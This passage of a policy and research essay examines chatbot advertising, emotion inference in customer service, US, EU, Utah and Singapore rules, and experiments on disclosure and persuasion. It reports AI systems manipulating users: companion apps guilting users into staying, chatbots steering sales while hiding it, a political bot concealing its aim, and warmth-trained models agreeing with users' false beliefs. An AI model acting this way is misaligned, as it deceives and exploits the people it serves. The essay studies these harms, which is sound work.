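In October 2025 more than thirty privacy, consumer and children's groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop Meta's plan. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies, warning that chatbots could exploit users' trust and emotional attachment to sell to them. Meta's and OpenAI's published terms partly address these concerns. Meta excludes its seven topics, and OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers and away from sensitive conversations. However, neither company gave up using past conversations, which is the practice that depends most on trust.

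*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asked how a language model could tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. OpenAI's November policy partly answers this. Its system considers the subject, whether it is central to the conversation, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. OpenAI has not published an error rate for this system.

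Cox's article raised a different complaint, that users probably do not know advertisers can target them by phone number. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. The reply addresses data security, but users still would not know which company had put them on a list or why.

### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

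No US federal law specifically covers ads based on AI conversations. The FTC can act under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

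Deception is the more useful of the two here because it lets the FTC enforce companies' own promises. If OpenAI regularly showed ads to people writing about a death in the family, the FTC could argue that the company's ad policies had misled them. The slightly perverse result is that a company runs less risk if it promises nothing about emotional moments than if it promises to respect them.

An unfairness case would fit a company that had made no promises. The woman could hardly avoid an ad whose trigger she did not know about, but buying a spa weekend at the normal price is not a substantial injury. The case would be stronger if the ad were for gambling or expensive loans. An FTC staff lawyer wrote in May 2023 that people should know if an AI product is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship. But this was only guidance, and it concerned hidden advertising, not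 labelled ads with hidden triggers.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. But Meta is already under a 2020 order, issued after a $5 billion penalty, that forbids it to misrepresent how it protects users' privacy. Breaking the order can lead to further penalties, so Meta's statement about its seven excluded topics carries more legal weight than a similar statement from OpenAI.

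In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the operator of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they use or share personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm, especially to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show whether a company uses signs of emotion to decide what to sell, which outsiders cannot find out.

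### EU consent for advertising profiles

The GDPR does not say that advertising profiles always need consent, but the EU's Court of Justice came close to saying so in July 2023. In a case about Facebook, it held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to personalise ads with their data unless they agree. The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms such as Facebook and Instagram from showing ads based on profiles that use specially protected data. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an online platform. These rules may explain why Meta left the EU out.

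OpenAI started showing ads in 31 European countries in late August 2026. Its email to users there promised not to personalise them at first, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, personalised ads, which draw on past chats, ad history and information from advertisers, require consent. Generic ads have legitimate interest as their legal basis and use the current chat, the user's location, device type and the time of day. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that some reports wrongly suggested OpenAI would never use past chats, although it may do so once a user consents.

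Digiday notes that users can withdraw their consent at any time. But Europeans who refuse personalisation still get ads based on the current topic, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The woman's remark about being worn out is part of her current chat, so refusing consent would keep what she confided last month out of ad selection, but not that remark.

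OpenAI can argue that generic ads are like ads for boots in a hiking magazine, which need no profile of the reader. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the magazine's articles are the same for everyone, while the "context" in ChatGPT is a private message. Since the Budapest Bank case, a company that relies on legitimate interest must also show that it has weighed the effect on people, which may be greater for someone confiding in an assistant than for someone reading a magazine. Cornelißen stresses that no authority or court has yet assessed OpenAI's legal basis.

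The right to object may matter more. OpenAI confirms that Europeans can object to having their data used for direct marketing. If regulators classed generic ads as direct marketing, as the Hungarian authority did with the bank's search for unhappy callers, users could keep their conversations out of ad selection without paying or accepting fewer messages. In California, the right to opt out of the sale of data would hardly help, because OpenAI chooses the ads itself and does not give advertisers the conversations.

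### Utah's rule for mental-health chatbots

Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, HB 452, is the clearest example of a law that directly regulates the use of conversations for advertising. It has applied since May 2025 and covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help people manage a mental-health condition.

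A chatbot covered by the law may advertise a product in the conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad and discloses any business relationship behind it. The supplier must also not use what the user writes for any of these purposes:

- to decide whether to show an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself
- to decide which product or kind of product to advertise
- to customise how the ad appears.

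These bans cover timing, topic and mood far more completely than either company's policy. They apply whether or not the supplier has inferred an emotion, so nobody has to prove that it did. The supplier may still suggest that a user see a licensed therapist. With a few exceptions, it may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

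The law probably does not cover ChatGPT or Meta AI, because OpenAI and Meta do not offer them as therapists, although many people use them that way. Extending the rule to every assistant would be costly. OpenAI says that ads pay for free access, and ads that ignored the conversation would earn much less. The rule would also need rewording, because OpenAI reads users' messages to withhold ads from grieving people, and a literal ban on using messages to decide whether to show an ad would forbid that too.

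A more moderate rule would let general assistants choose ads by topic but bar them from using a user's state of mind to time or adapt ads, except to withhold them. This rule would be hard to enforce because a relevance score can mix topic and mood, as in the auction above. Proposals such as the People-First Chatbot Bill would also set rules for chatbots in general.

### Why the label "advertisement" does not explain the timing

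The woman can see from the label that the spa hotel paid for the space, but not whether she got the ad because of her question about dinners, her remark about being worn out, the time of day, or a list the hotel had put her on. A meal-kit ad shown at noon after she asked for a recipe would carry the same label.

The label also does little to change how she sees the assistant. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imagined chatbot that chose ads from intimate disclosures. They objected that it was both a source of support and an advertising platform, and that users could not tell which role a recommendation came from. One of their examples was a user who admits to a gambling problem and then sees casino promotions. OpenAI bans such ads and places no ads in conversations about gambling, so in ChatGPT the concern applies mainly to milder cases.

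The "About this ad" option in ChatGPT does more than a label because it gives the user a reason for the ad. To explain the timing, it would also have to reveal what decided the auction, for example that the hotel would have lost without her remark. Even the hotel does not know this. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that ChatGPT matches ads to queries that OpenAI's own system writes and that advertisers cannot see.

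OpenAI has good reason to keep these queries from advertisers, since they may contain private details, but that reason does not apply to the user, who supplied the details. If she could open the ad and read the query "relaxing weekend break for someone who is worn out", she would know that her mood had influenced the ad and could decide whether to mention it next time.

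## Experiments on disclosure, consent and emotional appeals

Most of the rules described so far rely on informing customers or asking for their agreement. They assume that people who know what a company is doing will look after their own interests. Researchers have tested this assumption many times by telling people that they are talking to a machine, but hardly at all for emotion inference, although EU law now requires companies to tell people about that too.

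### The 2019 sales calls

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls followed a fixed structure and offered a loan renewal. When customers did not know the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot reduced purchases by 79.7%.

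Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the calls sooner and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo said in a Fox School of Business account (2020) that people had no problem being rude to a caller they knew was a robot. Since the same bot did well when customers didn't know what it was, the researchers attributed the difference to prejudice against machines.

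The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before. It was also smaller when the company disclosed the bot late in the call, which EU law now rules out. Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the 79.7% figure is probably too high today.

### Smaller losses in newer studies

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's voice bot called 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the bot disclosed at the start that it was a bot. This drop is much smaller than the fall in loan sales, perhaps because a driver who hangs up on a dispatcher may miss paid work.

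The platform also added interjections and filler words to make the bot sound more human. Responses rose by more than 5.6%, conversations lasted 24.9% longer and drivers were 10.1% more likely to indicate that they would accept an order. These additions helped even when the platform disclosed that it was using a bot, and drivers gave the bot more information when it used them. A company can therefore obey a disclosure law and recover some of the loss from disclosure by making its bot sound more human.

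Bots that are openly AI can now sell well. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial on 100 websites between May and September 2026 that randomly showed 14.8 million visitors no AI agent, a general-purpose model or Javo, a sales bot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On the 20 sites with human chat staff, a further group got the usual human chat. Both bots carried the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent (margin of error 5.1% to 14.9%). On the sites with human chat, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo bought something, against 11.20% of those who chatted with an employee, and each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much.

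Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, which is a reason for caution. The trial also had no undisclosed bot for comparison, so it cannot show how disclosure affected sales. But the disclosed bot sold as well as human staff, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% drop in sales from disclosure. The difference may be partly because the shoppers had chosen to chat, while the loan customers were answering an unsolicited call.

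### How the notice is given

De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, tested different ways of disclosing that the agent taking orders for an invented fast-food service was a bot. The bot made no errors. The first experiment, with 160 people, varied only whether its greeting included the words "I am a chatbot". Participants then rated their trust in the company from 1 to 7.

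| Experiment and type of disclosure | Trust without disclosure | Trust with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| First: in the greeting | 5.26 | 4.81 |
| Second: in the greeting, plain and formal chat | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| Second: in the greeting, friendly chat with emojis and the customer's name | 5.03 | 5.23 |
| Third: during the chat | 5.26 | 3.82 |
| Third: before the chat began | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Disclosing the bot during a plain chat lowered trust, but a friendly style or an earlier notice removed the effect. The figures are rough because the size of the drop varied a lot between the experiments, and participants in the first two were about 22 years old on average and were recruited through social media. In the first experiment, people who knew about the bot were almost as willing to buy as those who did not.

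Early notices may do companies no harm because customers barely take them in. De Cicco and colleagues compare such a notice to a cookie message that people accept automatically. If that explains the finding, early notices don't inform customers much either. A company may still conclude from the finding that it can be honest without harming itself if it discloses early enough.

*Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) supports this second reading. In its experiment, 194 people discussed a complaint about a food order with a chatbot called Sara, which told half of them that it was a chatbot. The disclosure had no significant effect, even on whether people realised they were dealing with a machine. In eight interviews, customers cared more about Sara's friendly tone and willingness to help than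 about the disclosure. The experiment did not measure purchases.

Hiding a bot can also backfire. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform, in which participants dealt with a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human or an agent whose identity the platform did not reveal. Only participants who were not told the agent's identity behaved strategically and were less satisfied. Van der Goot and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which disclosure raised customers' trust when the chatbot failed to solve their problem, presumably because they expected less of a machine.

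### Knowing about the AI and being persuaded anyway

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the EU's approach to chatbot disclosure in the week before its disclosure requirement took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side, and measured their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. One group got no disclosure. A second saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position to argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

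Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by only 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions. This last group also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign behind it.

The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. People had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. Different expectations may also explain much of the gap between the studies. The loan customers in 2019 probably mistook the fluent voice for a person's, so the disclosure surprised them, while someone who opens a chat window in 2026 expects a machine.

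The experiment was about politics, and the researchers chose issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. The result may not fully apply to shops, because people already know that a shop's assistant is there to sell them something. They do not know, however, that the assistant favours certain products, or that they were shown an offer because software had labelled them anxious.

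In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using a search page or a chatbot. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked which books, if any, the system had promoted. The last column in the table gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who had noticed nothing as zero.

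| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly named promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

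A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little more influence than a search page. Most of the chatbot's influence came from instructions to persuade, and labels with an upfront warning reduced the effect by only 5.7 points. That reduction was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, because the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten points. They also recruited the two groups a few weeks apart. More than half of the people who saw the labels and the warning still chose a sponsored book.

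The chatbots' methods help explain why the labels had so little effect. The wording choices that best predicted success were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored book was almost universal and did not predict success. A "Sponsored" label identifies the book a chatbot is promoting but gives the customer no sign that the chatbot is also talking down the others.

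It is less clear that the participants were worse off. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. The books cost less than $10, and people may resist persuasion more when they are choosing a loan or an insurance policy. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

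### Telling customers that software reads their emotions

There seems to be no published experiment comparing what customers reveal and buy when some are told that software is estimating their emotions and others are not. Companies in the EU can no longer run one on live calls, because leaving out the notice would break the AI Act. They could still compare different wordings of the notice, and companies elsewhere could run the full experiment.

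The nearest evidence comes from three experiments by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, one of them with a live language model, in which chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), this empathy often provoked reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to threaten their control or cross a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions, thought the chatbot less competent and rated the service lower. The same empathy from a human employee still helped.

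This agrees with an older result from Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), in which 155 people asked for help with a missing item from an order. Cheerfulness improved their view of the service if they thought they were dealing with a human, but made no difference if they thought they were dealing with a bot.

By contrast, *No Hard Feelings* found that participants were more satisfied and less verbally aggressive when an AI voice agent was empathic. The study included interactions that went well and ones that failed, and empathy helped most when the service failed. The wording may matter here, because a voice agent can sound kind without telling the customer that it has noticed her anger, while a chatbot that mirrors her frustration in text makes the recognition explicit.

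Customers in Han's experiments resented the chatbot when it showed that it had recognised their feelings. Software that silently moves an angry caller up the queue gives the caller no such display to resent. The experiments may therefore give companies a reason to stop displaying their inferences about customers' emotions, but not to stop making them.

A notice could also change how openly people talk. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI chatbots. A few associated empathy with less risk in sharing information, and some expected an empathic chatbot to protect their privacy better. Others raised concerns about oversharing before the interviewer had mentioned privacy. Interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. The expectation of better protection is mistaken, because a kind reply does not change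 what the company may do with the conversation.

Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2023) found that sharing information with AI lowered people's trust in the brand, especially if they cared a lot about privacy. Trust fell less when the company told them it kept their information confidential. A notice about emotion inference might therefore damage trust less if it also stated that the company deletes the result after the call, but this still needs testing.

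### Consent without understanding

Consent depends even more than notice on whether people understand what the company is telling them. *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, tested whether they do. The researchers argue that genuine consent, whether opt-in or opt-out, requires people to know how companies collect and use their data.

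In the autumn 2022 survey, a nationally representative sample of 2,014 American adults judged 17 true-or-false statements about how companies use data, and 77% got nine or fewer right, barely better than guessing. According to the school's summary, *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, 80% believed that what companies know about them can cause them harm. Joseph Turow, the lead researcher, said that people do not feel able to protect their data even if they want to. The report calls this "dark resignation".

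Facebook funded the survey with an unrestricted grant, but this does little to undermine the findings, which reflect poorly on companies that depend on data. A more serious objection is that a quiz tests general knowledge, and a person can make a sensible decision about one clear question without knowing the law. A bank that asks "May our software estimate your mood from your voice during this call?" explains more than most privacy policies do. But the caller would also need to know what the bank does with the result, how often it is wrong and whether refusing has any consequences for her.

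The survey was not about emotion inference. Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) offer the best British evidence on that subject in *On manipulation by emotional AI*. They first held ten focus groups with 46 people, using fictional stories about everyday products to make the technology easier to imagine, and then surveyed 2,068 adults chosen to represent the UK population. Large majorities were worried about manipulation through social media that profiles emotions and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice. Focus group participants objected mainly to companies covertly exploiting weaknesses.

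People view emotion-reading technology more favourably when it is meant to care for them. *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation*, a 2026 survey of potential users and family caregivers, found that 86.6% were willing to try a care device that recognises emotions. But 57.9% worried that emotional data might leak or be misused, and 54.5% distrusted the accuracy of such devices. Many respondents must therefore have been willing to try a device whose accuracy they doubted.

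Neither survey asked about a bank or a shop. Customers in distress who want help may react like the people in the care survey, while those who suspect a sales trick may react like the people in the focus groups. Surveys also measure what people say about an imagined product, and no study appears to have counted how many callers would press 1 to let a company analyse their emotions.

### Guilt and curiosity at goodbye

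Emotional appeals can work on people who know perfectly well that they are talking to AI. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps reply when a user wants to leave. They had a language model play a user on six apps, exchange a few messages and then write something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

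- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at a benefit or reward for staying
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye
- describing the chatbot as physically holding the user back.

On five of the apps, an average of about 37% of the replies used at least one of these tactics. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, so manipulation is not inevitable in a companion app. The study does not establish whether the companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

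The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as neutral replies did. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Participants who felt manipulated were also more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially after clingy or coercive replies.

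Some of this would carry over to selling. A customer is unlikely to feel guilty about leaving an airline's bot after four minutes. But people can be curious without being attached to a bot, so a shop could use a line like "Before you go, I've found something for you." Subscription companies have the most similar incentive, since they earn money for as long as the customer stays. The experiments counted messages, though, and extra messages may not lead to extra sales. A shop that depends on repeat customers would also have more to lose from making them angry.

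A company could end up with such tactics without asking for them. Tannenbaum trained Javo partly on pairs of seller replies from similar points in a conversation, rewarding the reply that had come before a sign of progress, such as a stated intention to buy. If a sympathetic remark or a hint of urgency tends to come before a purchase, this training will favour it, whatever the customer's reason for buying. Other training examples taught Javo not to invent discounts or make claims missing from the catalogue. In the trial, returns and complaints stayed within preset limits, which suggests that the bot did not rely on crude pressure.

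### Warmer models make more mistakes

Kind replies can mislead customers even if nobody intends it. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained five language models on replies reworded to sound warmer. The instructions were to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings, while keeping all factual details the same.

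The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering factual questions, giving medical advice and responding to conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly if the user sounded sad. They did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a company that checked only those tests would miss the problem.

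The result matters for the customers emotion inference is supposed to help. Suppose the woman who has just been burgled tells her insurer's bot, "I'm so frightened. At least the policy covers my mother's jewellery, doesn't it?" If the policy excludes jewellery, the bot has to contradict a frightened person, the situation in which warm models did worst. If it agrees with her instead, she may buy the policy because of a false statement that no one at the company chose to make.

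Shops and insurers can reduce this risk more easily than the makers of general assistants, because they can answer most of their customers' questions from their records. Javo had to look up products and policies, and a filter checked its statements about prices, discounts and policies against the site's data before customers saw them. Such a filter could catch the error about the jewellery, but it would be less likely to catch a vague reassurance such as "You'll be well protected with this one".

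Companies also have a motive to fix these errors, since a misinformed customer may demand a refund. They have less reason to give up a sympathetic tone that increases sales, even if customers, like those in the Dutch service chats, are more grateful for an explanation.

### What customers can do with a notice

The lost sales in the 2019 experiment explain why businesses resist disclosure. For customers, though, preventing some of those sales may have been the purpose of the notice. One person who ended the call may have avoided a loan that a persuasive voice would have talked him into, while another may have turned down a loan he needed because he disliked robots. Distinguishing these cases would require a follow-up on how the buyers and refusers fared, because the purchase rate counts both as lost sales.

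The laboratory studies mostly gave participants no option to walk away. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, and Salvi and colleagues' participants had to choose a book. The results therefore show how well a notice protects people who stay in the conversation. Notices that revealed the chatbot's instructions protected them considerably better than notices that only identified the AI or the sponsor, which protected them poorly. Outside the laboratory, a customer can also respond to a notice by leaving, if the company offers another way to get the same thing done.

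A notice about emotion inference would probably have more effect than an AI label has today, because it would be news to most people. For the same reason, it may also cost companies more, and they have an incentive to make it as forgettable as the law allows. A notice such as "Software estimates your mood and uses it to decide what to offer you" is closer to the instructions that halved the political chatbot's influence, but the AI Act requires companies to disclose only that software estimates mood, not how they use the estimate.

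## Proposals for giving customers control over emotion inference

Engineers, regulators, campaigners and academics have proposed ways to give people more control over software that reads or imitates emotion. None of the proposals deals only with customer service. This section considers what difference each would make to two customers from earlier sections: the man who types "Nine days without internet and you charge me the full price?" into a telecoms company's chat, and the woman in Fresno who is labelled "angry" when she calls about a broken sofa.

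### Standards that companies can choose to follow

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014, is a voluntary technical standard from an international association of engineers. It gives guidance on developing, running and retiring systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. The IEEE P7014 Working Group, which wrote the standard, says it covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions. This scope is wider than that of the AI Act's notice duty because it includes software that analyses typed words and chatbots that only sound caring.

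IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, an article on the thinking behind the standard, makes developers responsible for explaining how and why a system selects emotional data, turns them into an estimate and acts on that estimate. They must explain this to anyone the system might affect. The telecoms company would have to tell the man that his wording produced the label "angry" and that the label moved him up the queue. Budapest Bank could not have explained its system this way, because its vendor kept the method secret.

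In February 2026 IEEE approved a follow-on, IEEE 7014.1, *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), which applies to general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, agent, assistant or similar partner. A chatbot that answers billing questions would hardly count as a partner, but Mia, the shop assistant that kept asking a widow how she was sleeping, could.

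About 70 people worked on the follow-on for 18 months and agreed on 29 recommendations, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. They recommended that developers disclose that the product is a machine, avoid manipulation and flattery, protect emotional and biometric signals, and not overstate what the system understands. The lab's summary mentions consent only for chatbots that imitate the dead and does not include a right to refuse emotion inference.

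A voluntary standard will appeal least to the companies that need it most. The lab responds that regulators and courts can cite the standard as evidence of reasonable design. A court could then ask why a shop ignored free, published advice, even if no law required the shop to follow it. But this depends on the standard becoming well known, and the lab names no company in its announcement that has adopted it. Andrew McStay, who chaired the follow-on, argues in *Emulated Empathy* (2025) for combining standards with regulation.

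### Singapore's information card

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots on 20 July 2026, and companies have already signed up. The guidelines recommend that each chatbot have an "info card", a single page similar to a medicine label. The card should cover what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. When someone first uses the chatbot, the company should show a short safety statement with a link to the card.

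The scope includes customer-service bots, and IMDA gives Singapore Airlines' chatbot as an example. Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe will publish cards within twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*.

The minimum is one concrete statement in each area. The telecoms company could therefore complete its card by stating that its bot answers questions about bills, sometimes makes mistakes and keeps conversations for 90 days, and by giving an email address for complaints. It would not have to mention the label "angry". IMDA's longer list of suggested disclosures covers the data a chatbot collects, who can see them and whether users can opt out of training, but not what the company infers about a user's mood. A card would not help the woman in Fresno either, because the guidelines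 apply to chatbots and she is talking to an employee.

IMDA could fix the first problem by adding to its list a suggestion that companies tell users whether the chatbot estimates their moods, what the company does with the estimates, and how to turn the estimation off.

Research on cookie-style notices suggests that most customers with an urgent problem will not open a card. But journalists, consumer groups and competitors can read it and compare it with what the chatbot does. IMDA similarly argues that the public can measure companies against their published commitments. The cards will probably stay voluntary for now. When a member of parliament asked about mandatory disclosure for sensitive uses of AI, MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, replied that it would consider how companies use the technology, what harm might result and how well existing measures work.

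### A model law without a customer-service exemption

Three American advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, want binding rules. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), drafted in January, is a text that any legislature can adopt. It covers every automated system that simulates conversation, including those used for customer service. Oregon and Washington passed chatbot laws two months later, and both exempt customer service.

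The main restrictions concern data:

- As in Utah's rule for mental-health chatbots, a company may not use a conversation to choose, time or adapt advertisements.
- It may use personal data from outside the conversation to shape the chatbot's replies only if this is necessary for something the user expressly asked for and the user has consented.
- It needs an adult's consent to train models on a conversation, and may not train on minors' conversations at all.
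- It may not profile users' personality or behaviour beyond what an express request requires.
- It may not sell conversations.

Consent must follow a separate, plainly worded request, and refusing must take no more steps than agreeing. Continuing the chat does not count as consent.

The second rule would help the man with the broken internet in a way the drafters may not have had in mind. The bill counts inferences as personal data, so the label "angry" is covered, and the company would need his consent to use it to shape the bot's replies. The bot could still respond to his actual words without consent. Moving him up the queue is harder to classify because it is not a reply. Only the ban on profiling could apply, and one angry message is arguably not a "behavioral characteristic", though a note that he is "quick to complain" would be.

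The advertising rule would stop ChatGPT from using a user's remark that she was worn out to choose an ad for a spa hotel, or a question about dinners to choose an ad for a meal kit. It would probably not stop Mia from recommending a weighted blanket to the widow. The bill defines an advertisement as something a chatbot provider displays in return for payment or another benefit from the brand, and a shop that promotes its own stock receives no such payment.

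Customers could sue for $5,000 for each breach of the data rules, or for their actual losses if greater. The bill also declares every breach an injury, which is meant to overcome the problem that defeated the clothing customers in *Lien v. Talkdesk*. This would help mainly in state courts. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that Congress cannot turn a harmless breach into a concrete injury just by letting people sue over it, and federal judges would probably apply the same reasoning to a state law.

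Companies could fairly object that the legislation would burden ordinary service. If a customer asked a bot about his bill, the bot would need his consent before looking it up, because the bill is personal data from outside the conversation. Customers would see a consent request in nearly every useful chat and soon accept without reading it. A company could reduce the annoyance by asking once, when a customer logs in, but it would be simpler to require consent only for data the bot doesn't need to answer the customer's question.

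The bill bars companies from giving worse service or higher prices to people who refuse to let their data train a model, but it gives no such protection to people who refuse emotion inference.

### Letting the customer overrule the label

The researcher R. S. Kim proposes that people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, an idea Kim calls "affective sovereignty". In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim recalls a job candidate whom software marked as unenthusiastic after a video interview. The candidate said she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

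Kim builds customer control into what the software minimises. Ordinary emotion software minimises only its prediction errors. Kim's version adds a penalty for contradicting what the user reports and another for manipulating the user's feelings, and minimises the total. When the software is unsure, asking the user often gives the lowest total.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 10 points for contradicting a caller and 2 points for asking her. If the software is 70% confident that the woman in Fresno is angry, asserting the label carries an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so it asks. At 90% confidence the average penalty falls to 1 point, so it keeps the label without asking. The break-even point is 80%. But a classifier's confidence estimates how outside listeners would label her voice, so at 70% confidence the real risk of contradicting her could be much higher than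 30%.

Before the emotion label reached the employee's screen, the system would ask the customer, "Would you say you're angry about this?" She could confirm the label, correct it, perhaps by explaining that she is hard of hearing and talks loudly, or decline to answer, in which case the retailer should store nothing. The software should not repeat a mistake she has corrected on her next call, and Kim proposes measuring how often it does.

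In Kim's simulations, the share of cases in which the software contradicted the user fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, and repeated errors fell from 36.4% to 13.2%, but the software deferred to the user in about 70% of decisions. Some of the improvement may come from the software making fewer claims that could be wrong. Kim plans a study with 48 people but had not run it when the account was published.

A call centre with 200 employees who each take 40 calls a day handles 8,000 calls a day. If the software made one estimate per call and questioned callers on 70% of the estimates, it would ask 5,600 questions. At ten seconds each, they would take nearly 16 hours, or 1% of the staff's combined working time. If it made five estimates per call, the questions would take 5% of that time, and callers would hear an average of 3.5 questions about their feelings.

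The callers' irritation may be the bigger drawback. In experiments by Han and colleagues, customers resented a chatbot that showed it had recognised their emotions, and a direct question makes the recognition hard to miss. A company that asks seven callers in ten how they feel could also ask all ten and do without the software. The right may be less burdensome to use after the call, through a text message with the label and a link to change it. The customer could then keep a wrong label out of her file, but too late to affect how the employee treated her.

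### Could better software make the right unnecessary?

Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that adding more listeners cannot always settle which emotion a voice expresses. If half of a very large group would hear anger in a voice and half would hear disappointment, asking more people will never produce a single correct label.

One measure of this disagreement is D = 1 − Σ p(k)², where p(k) is the share of listeners who choose emotion k. Unanimous listeners give D = 0, and an even split between two emotions gives 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Small panels understate disagreement because the average result with n listeners is (1 − 1/n) × D, so a panel of five would average 0.4 instead of 0.5 for an even split. A classifier can therefore be highly confident about a voice that people hear in two ways.

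Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot measure even in principle. The person concerned knows her own circumstances, so she should make the final decision. Companies would have to tell her which emotion the software assigned and with what confidence, and let her correct or reject that label.

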